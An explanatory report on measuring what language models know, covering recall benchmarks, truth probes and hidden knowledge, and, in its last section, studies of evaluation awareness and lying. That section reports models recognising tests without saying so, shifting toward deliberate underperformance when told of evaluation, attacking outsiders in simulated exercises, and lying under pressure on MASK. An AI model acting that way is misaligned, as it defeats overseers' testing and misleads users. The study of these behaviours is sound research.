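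The researchers kept only facts that had one correct answer and were not expected to change, which is narrower than what people usually mean by "knowledge". They would have excluded the acetaminophen limit on a bottle of Extra Strength Tylenol, for example, because it has changed before.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

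Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning might help with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", even though it has no steps to work through. Reasoning might make the replies more varied, so that at least one of the eight is right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might lead the model to recall related details that help it find the stored fact, much as people recover a name on the tip of the tongue by thinking about related things.

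Thinking could raise a model's chance of giving at least one correct answer in eight tries by making its replies more varied, but more variety could not make the model correct more consistently. The models trained to think did become more consistent, which counts against that explanation. Most of the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to be consistently correct. A tester who adds "think step by step" to a prompt may therefore make a model look more knowledgeable if one correct answer is enough, but less knowledgeable if the model must be correct consistently.

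It is harder to tell whether a model inferred an answer or recalled it. Calderon and colleagues favour recall, because thinking helps much more with encoded facts and the facts are simple. They acknowledge that the evidence does not rule out inference, since a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that knowledge excludes luck. The Oasis inference is only an educated guess, because Manchester had other clubs. On that view, a model that reached the right answer this way would pass the test without having known the answer.

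Some of the "hidden knowledge" that researchers read from a model's internal states may be facts that the model would output with a better prompt or more thinking.

### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski, at TU Dresden, test models without choosing questions. In their benchmark, BeQu, they give a model the name of a person, place, event or other entity and ask for all the facts it knows about that entity. The model replies with three-part statements, such as "Robbie Ryan, date of birth, 1970". The benchmark has 10,000 entities, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles that met length and clarity requirements. For each entity, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents as a reference. In September and October 2026 they tested 20 models on a sample of 500 entities.

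They score each model in two ways. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports. Coverage, which the researchers call recall in the usual sense of information retrieval, is the share of the statements in the reference that follow from what the model wrote. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1, 0.452, with 64.0 per cent precision and 34.9 per cent coverage. GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, had the highest precision at 92.8 per cent, but its coverage was only 8.9 per cent. No model's coverage exceeded 35 per cent.

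Low coverage is weak evidence of ignorance. The prompt told models to expect as few as five or ten facts for a less popular subject, while the reference contained 110 statements per entity on average, so a model that followed the prompt could not have covered most of them. Asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 20.7 to 27.4 per cent but lowered its precision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. Its coverage rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute mainly to a greater willingness to assert facts.

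The clearest case is GPT-5, which had encoded 95 per cent of the facts in WikiProfile but had an F1 of only 0.165 in a smaller BeQu experiment, mostly because of low coverage. The next version, GPT-5.1, scored 0.417. The two benchmarks use different facts, but a large change in how readily the models list facts is a more likely explanation than a large change in what they had stored. How readily a model lists facts can also vary by subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of safety training.

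BeQu also includes 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts". The correct reply is an empty list. GPT-5.4 made up 213 statements about 22 of these entities, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout made up 617 about 91. Whether DeepSeek or Llama did worse depends on whether the tester counts statements or entities, because DeepSeek wrote about 45 statements for each entity it accepted as real and Llama wrote about seven. Questions only about real entities would not have revealed this problem.

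Open-ended replies are harder to mark than short answers. BeQu uses a fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B, as its judge, and the judge agreed with people on 80 per cent of 200 statements (84 per cent for precision and 75 per cent for coverage). To find out which errors it tends to make, Giordano and Razniewski gave it statements from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5 per cent of them. When they replaced part of each statement with a detail from another entity, such as somebody else's birthplace, it accepted only 2.2 per cent. The judge is therefore much more likely to reject a true statement than to accept a false one of this kind.

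Gemini 3 Flash's precision was 64 per cent, but the reference contradicted only 8.8 per cent of its statements. For the other 27.2 per cent, the passages given to the judge were not enough to settle whether the statements were true. In one case, a model placed a college in Rajarhat, while the passages gave its location only as Kolkata, the city that contains Rajarhat. The coverage figures are also uncertain, because the reference is incomplete. In a check on 100 entities, 20 web documents contained only 41 per cent of the information found in 200 documents.

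### Getting the answer right every time

Under the WikiProfile rule, a model can count as knowing a fact even if it gets it wrong on three tries out of eight. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. The exam, from Google, has 544 easy questions, many of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Most of the questions test perception and reasoning more than stored facts, but knowing the answer to the mug question is still propositional knowledge.

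Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so it must give 16 correct answers out of 16. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. The weakest model passed 18.6 per cent.

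The drop is smaller than it would be if errors fell at random. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. With random errors it would have passed about 70 per cent of families (0.978 to the 16th power), but it passed 92.4 per cent. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, where it is right much less than 97.8 per cent of the time. On most of the exam it is right more often than that.

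Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97 per cent accuracy with random errors, it would fail most tasks of 23 steps or more. If errors are concentrated, a long task may succeed when it avoids the model's weak spots, and a short one may fail repeatedly when it doesn't. On this exam the main weak spot was vision, which accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

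Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models. We cannot tell from that figure how many families a person would answer without a mistake, so the exam cannot show that people know these answers and models do not.

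The strictness of a rule that allows no errors also depends heavily on the number of tries. A model that is wrong once in a hundred tries has an 85 per cent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row, but only a 37 per cent chance of giving 100. A model that is wrong once in ten tries has a 19 per cent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Reporting that a model was right every time therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of tries.

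### Whether thinking, tools and search count

GPT-5 knew 61.8 per cent of the facts in WikiProfile without thinking, and 84.1 per cent when facts it knew only with thinking are also counted. The second figure slightly overstates what a user would get with thinking switched on, because models lose some facts when they think. Anyone reporting how much GPT-5 "knows" has to choose between these figures, and that choice changes the result more than switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro does.

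There is a good case for counting thinking as part of the system, because it draws on nothing outside the model, and people who need a moment to remember a name are usually said to know it. But thinking costs money and takes time, and some products limit it or leave it off. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models needed thinking to recall 10 to 20 per cent of facts. A claim that a model knows those facts, based on tests with thinking, would be wrong for a product that answers immediately.

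Search is different because the information comes from outside. Someone who has to look up the capital of Burkina Faso doesn't know it until they read the answer, and then they know it at least for a while. By the same reasoning, a model doesn't already know a fact just because it can search for it, but it may know the fact once it has retrieved a page that states it.

All three groups of researchers tested models without search. Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. These choices make sense for studying what a model learned in training, but they are less useful to a customer who wants the current dose limit on a bottle of Tylenol, since a model without search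 cannot look up whether the label has changed.

Search can also make a model's answers worse. A model that remembers the American limit correctly might find a page about the Canadian bottle and give the wrong figure. A tester making a claim about a product should test it with the same thinking time, tools and search that customers will have. For a claim about what the model has stored, the tester should switch the tools off and report having done so.

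Products that decide when to think or search also need to be tested on whether the model recognises that its first answer may not be good enough. Calderon and colleagues describe this as a separate ability that models have yet to develop fully. A model that is confident in an outdated dose limit may never look up the new one, even if the search tool works perfectly.

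## Evidence from inside the model

Calderon and colleagues used a model's output to infer what it had stored. Researchers can also examine the model's internal states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or part of a word and passes to the next layer. Outsiders can record these states only if the developer has published the model's parameters, which is one reason most studies of this kind use small open models.

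### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, the simple classifier that Fierro and colleagues suggested for testing intellectual virtue. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They recorded the internal state at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In this model the state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

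p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the internal state, μ is the average state in the training data, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The function σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the true and false labels on 70 per cent of the statements, and the researchers then test the probe on the other 30 per cent. They call w a "truth direction" because the probe gives a statement a higher probability of being true when its state lies further along w.

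Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, by Bürger and colleagues, that classified 94 per cent of test statements correctly from the states of Llama-3-8B. Researchers often report a different measure, AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

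A high score shows that a simple formula can predict the labels from the model's internal states. The formula may be detecting truth, or something that usually accompanies truth in the test data. The score also does not show whether the model uses the information.

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

Probes allow researchers to ask whether a model stores more facts than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that applies to both. They hold that a model that knows a fact should score every correct answer above every plausible wrong one. For a question q and a scoring method S, knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that S ranks the right way:

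K(q, S) = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

The sum runs over Ω, the set of all pairs of one correct answer a and one wrong answer b. Each pair adds 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact under that scoring method.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Internal methods can also use its internal states, as a probe does. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

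Suppose the question is about the American limit for Extra Strength Tylenol, with one correct answer and four wrong ones. The scores in this table are invented:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 mg (correct) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 mg | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 3,900 mg | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 mg | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
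| 6,000 mg | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **K** | **3/4** | **2/4** | **4/4** |

The model would usually answer "4,000 mg". The probe ranks all four pairs correctly, while the better of the two external methods ranks three. If the same pattern held on average across many facts, the model would have hidden knowledge of them.

The probe in this example gives the correct answer a score of only 0.45, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would reject all five answers. *Inside-Out* reports a similar real case. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, which counts as perfect knowledge, but scored them at only 0.465 and 0.080. K therefore measures whether correct answers rank above wrong ones, not whether anything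 in the model marks them as true.

### What Inside-Out found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The test had about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a larger model mark them, and added the correct answer by hand whenever the tested model had not produced it.

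The probe beat all three external methods for every model and every subject. The average relative gap in K was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct already worked fairly well, which means it could recognise much of what it failed to produce.

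In 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never generated it. The figure fell to 7.2 per cent when the researchers counted only questions where the model had generated no other version of the correct answer and gave the added correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. Luck probably does not explain most of these cases. The researchers' counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

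The probe might also have partly favoured names written in the dataset's style, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The correct answers used to train the probe all matched the dataset's wording, and the answers added by hand came from the same dataset. Also adding wrong names from the dataset by hand would test this.

The hidden facts also had little practical use. When the models always took the most likely next word, they answered 21.2 per cent of questions correctly on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32 per cent when the correct answer was added to the samples, but users can't do this if they don't already know the answer.

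The 40 per cent figure also depends on which external methods the researchers tried. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but they tested three, used one wording of each question, and did not try to find the best prompt. The gap would be smaller with a better external method and larger with a better probe.

Later studies have tested parts of this result with other designs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe identified the right option more often than the model chose it. Other researchers have asked whether such gaps reflect knowledge.

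### What else a probe might detect

A probe might supply the knowledge itself. It has thousands of weights, so it could memorise the tested facts if they were in its training data. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. Halving the training data made little difference to the probe's performance.

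Hewitt and Liang proposed another control, which is to give words arbitrary labels and see whether the probe can learn those too. If it can, its success with real labels is weak evidence about the model.

A more persistent objection is that probes detect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark, quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), warn that some probes may find "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Negation is the clearest example. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier test of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences without negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

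Poulis and colleagues found that the result depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. One possible explanation is that it detected whether the city and country belonged together, as they do in the false sentence "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. But even a later-layer probe failed on harder tasks. When it was trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, it scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists.

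Probes can still work after some changes of wording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes failed on negated statements and on text from a different collection, but mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and informal.

A probe that seems to detect false sentences may only be detecting implausible ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) had models judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. A probe on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.962. It still scored 0.817 without the premises, so much of its success came from the conclusions alone. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the probe scored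 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, which is good evidence that the model had partly worked out what followed.

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly may only be detecting that the question is easy. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes on a different model's internal states. If Llama's states predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own states do, the probe has found nothing private to Qwen. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions, which could hide a real difference. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts and none for mathematics.

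A probe may detect that a model is recalling something it learned, whether or not the answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago. The link produces a correct answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born. In Llama-3-8B, detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when separating correct answers from errors that did not come from such a link, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors did come from one. The researchers sorted the errors by how strongly each answer depended on the named person, which built in some similarity between correct answers and linked errors. Measurements that did not use this sorting showed the same pattern.

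A probe cannot learn to distinguish the truth from what the model is supposed to say if the two match in every example it is trained on. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling an "ally" a secret number, 0 or 1, and telling a "rival" the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal states. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the number, it may only have read a retained copy of it.

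Question difficulty cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question. The Volvo example also shows a probe ranking the right answer above one that came from a misleading link. But properties of the answers, such as how they are written, could still explain part of the gap.

### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe normally requires statements that people have already labelled true or false. This is a problem if the aim is to find out what a model knows and people don't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with a rule of logic. It pairs each question answered "yes", written x⁺, with the same question answered "no", written x⁻. It then looks for a direction that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

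[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term prevents the method from giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features unrelated to knowledge can meet this rule perfectly. Any yes-or-no property of the question works, such as whether it mentions a city. If it does, the "yes" version scores 1 and the "no" version 0, and if it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Both terms are then exactly zero, even though the scores don't depend on which answer is true. The proof alone doesn't show that the method will settle on such a feature in practice, but the method did so in their experiments. They concluded that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent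 in the internal states.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for labels that are consistent with one another according to a model. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was secretly the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added misleading features to school mathematics problems. The accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points when the added feature was sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Changing the grammatical tense made a difference of less than 2 points for most methods.

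### Whether a better prompt would do

A fact that a probe detects inside a model may also be recoverable from the model's output scores. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of the logic questions set by Villuri and colleagues, half of which had the answer "no", so its replies showed no ability to do the task. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the questions by this margin gave an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

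The main problem was that the model always scored "yes" above "no", so its answer was always "yes". Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, as did putting four worked examples in the prompt. Letting the model reason first raised it to 90 per cent. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge was available in the model's output scores. This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers, but it applies less to *Inside-Out*, which compared the probe with output probabilities. A constant preference for "yes" raises the score of every candidate answer without changing which one ranks first. The logic questions also tested reasoning from premises in the prompt,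 whereas *Inside-Out* tested memory.

Separate evidence suggests that better elicitation brings out stored facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions that got at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised that number for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases.

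Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, single-try accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of those facts, it recovered most of the gain.

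Models also do not always use reasoning that would help them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more facts when prompted to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics or coding.

These results support the claim that models store facts they do not produce by default. They also suggest that a "hidden" fact is often one that the particular prompt failed to elicit. One could test this by taking the facts that ranked first in *Inside-Out* but never appeared, and trying to elicit them with worked examples and reasoning. Facts that then appeared reliably would no longer count as hidden, while the rest would be much stronger evidence for hidden knowledge than the original 9 per cent.

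### Four standards for a belief

Even if a probe finds something in a model that tracks truth and that no prompt brings out, the model may not believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled facts that the model should have learned | Features too unreliable to help explain the model's success |
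| Coherence | It respects logic and stays the same when a sentence is reworded | Features of the wording, such as whether a sentence contains "not" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Features that track truth about numbers, for example, but not about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output | Information that is present but plays no part in the output |

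Accuracy alone does not show that a model's internal representation tracks truth, because researchers can only test it on settled facts. For those facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners". Coherence is not enough either, because these alternatives can be just as consistent as truth. Contrast-consistent search goes wrong for the same reason.

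To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Marks and Tegmark did this by altering a model's states along a truth direction while it judged whether statements were true. If the judgements change accordingly, the model was probably using that information. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Switching a noun's representation from plural to singular should change the next verb from "are" to "is", but the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, a model trying to deceive would use a true belief to give a false answer.

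Uniformity is the requirement most open to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly because a single representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answer. A model might instead track truth differently for each subject. They accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of them.

*Inside-Out* meets these standards only in part. Its probe was more accurate than the external methods, and a single probe covered all four subjects, though it was also trained on all four. The researchers did not test coherence, since they used one wording per question and did not ask about related facts. They also did not alter the internal states to test whether the model uses them.

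The case for belief is weakest for the facts that the model never produced, because its answers give no evidence that it used them. It might still use them in other tasks, such as judging someone else's answer. Without evidence of that, the study supports the claim that the model has stored the information, but not that the model believes it.

Information in a model's internal states may not show up in its output, which matters to people who rely on that output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal states revealed hazards and how well its output dealt with them. A developer could use this finding to look for ways to improve the model, but a hospital told only that the model "knows" about the hazards might expect warnings that the model often does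 not give.

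## Claims that a model knows it is being tested or knows it is lying

It is harder to check what a model believes about its situation than to check a dose limit against a label, yet people draw serious conclusions from those beliefs. A model that attacks a real company has made a mistake if it believes the company is part of an exercise, but it looks deceptive if it knows the company is real and calls it fictional. The model's beliefs also matter when test results are good, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in ordinary use.

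Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". When they report that a model "knows it is being tested", they may mean that it said so unprompted, that it said so when asked, that a probe detected the recognition, or that the model behaved differently in a test. Research from 2026 shows that a model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### What models say about being tested

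Testers usually have a second model read the first one's reasoning and flag any statement that the task is a test. Such statements are often rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made them less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition.

A model that rarely mentions being tested may seldom recognise tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested 11.0 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 2.3 per cent of the time. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent.

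Asking a model whether it is being tested may lead it to consider the possibility for the first time. Its answer therefore shows that it can recognise the test, but not that it did so while working.

The rate of unprompted statements also depends on which text the testers read. Developers often show outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning, not the full text. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of a test in 5.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but 2.6 per cent of the summaries.

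Testers must also decide what counts as recognising a test. Donnelly and colleagues separated remarks that a prompt looked like an exam question from remarks that somebody was evaluating the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the open model Qwen3.5-27B made the exam remark 34.5 per cent of the time and never mentioned being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it made the exam remark 0.5 per cent of the time and mentioned being evaluated 14.0 per cent of the time.

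Statements that somebody was evaluating it also appeared in Qwen's output in 9.5 per cent of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, compared with 7.5 per cent on a safety test called StrongREJECT. Some WildChat users were trying to get around a model's safeguards, so a few of those statements may have been right. But a model that produces such statements about as often with real users as in a test is not distinguishing between the two. The rate in tests is therefore weak evidence of awareness unless it is compared with the rate in ordinary use.

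### What probes detect

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness inside six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, it did worse than chance.

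A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's 3,000 replies. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted which replies would show such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model (1 is perfect agreement).

The correlation is low partly because so few replies show awareness of being tested. In the model that showed it most often, only 6.1 per cent of replies did, so even a probe that ranked all of those replies at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For the model that showed it least often, the ceiling is about 0.07. The stronger evidence against the probe is that random directions predicted the judge's scores about as well as the probe did in most models. But pushing a model's internal states towards the "evaluator" side made it mention tests more often, so the direction does have some influence on what models write.

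A probe that separates two collections of prompts may be detecting their style. To get a better label, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its MMLU answers and 14.8 per cent of its WildChat answers when it was told that it belonged to a family of models that behave this way. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal states with ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all built on the original model, but none predicted it reliably.

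The sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared in only 5.0 per cent of the HarmBench answers, so it may mark exam-style questions more than tests in general. The two studies are compatible, because a probe can distinguish most test prompts from most ordinary ones without showing whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues report that studies disagree about how models' behaviour changes when they seem to recognise a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. Schoen and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in a model's reasoning, and this changed how often the model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Abdelnabi and Salem altered internal states instead,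 and the effects varied in size and direction between models.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. A correlation does not show that awareness of being tested caused the good behaviour, since an obviously artificial scenario might produce both. A model may still recognise the test after a statement saying so is deleted from its reasoning. Such edits may also change a short answer less than they change behaviour in a long task with many chances to act covertly.

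Testers can also tell a model that it is being evaluated. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026), models that were told this distorted information less, carried out fewer risky plans, and shifted slightly towards deliberate underperformance. All three changes made the models look safer, but the underperformance would mislead a laboratory that measures dangerous abilities.

The kind of test a model thinks it is in also matters. It may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are simulated, because nobody would get hurt, but hold back if it thinks testers are judging its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of awareness at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded whether each model tried to deliver an attack on outsiders.

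Claude Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32 per cent of runs, but it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its scores may not predict what it would do with a real target.

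### How MASK tests for lying

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so testing a model for lying requires finding out what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead.

Each item in the MASK benchmark concerns a proposition with a known answer. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same proposition without that incentive. A judge model identifies the position each reply takes. If the neutral replies agree with each other and the reply under pressure contradicts them, MASK counts the reply under pressure as a lie. MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answer with the known one.

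Suppose a company has printed the wrong limit for American Extra Strength Tylenol, 4,000 mg instead of 3,000 mg, and asks a model to defend its leaflet:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg | Honest and accurate |
| 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg | A lie |
| 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg | Honest but inaccurate |
| 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | A lie, although the statement is true |
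| Changes from prompt to prompt | 4,000 mg | Not a lie, because there is no settled belief to contradict |

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models lied readily under pressure. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the result is better evidence that a more accurate model need not be more honest than of how often models lie now. In 2026, Heidari and colleagues used 1,000 MASK prompts in their study of awareness. The six models rarely wrote that they were being tested, but the probe result does not settle whether they recognised the prompts as a test without mentioning it.

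The neutral answer is reasonable evidence of a belief, because it is consistent and the prompt gives the model no reason to mislead. But it does not meet the previous section's standards for beliefs, which also require evidence that the model relies on the information to produce its output. A model speaking for a company may be playing a part. That excuse is weaker if the reply goes to a customer who will act on it, but whether the customer is misled does not settle what the model believes.

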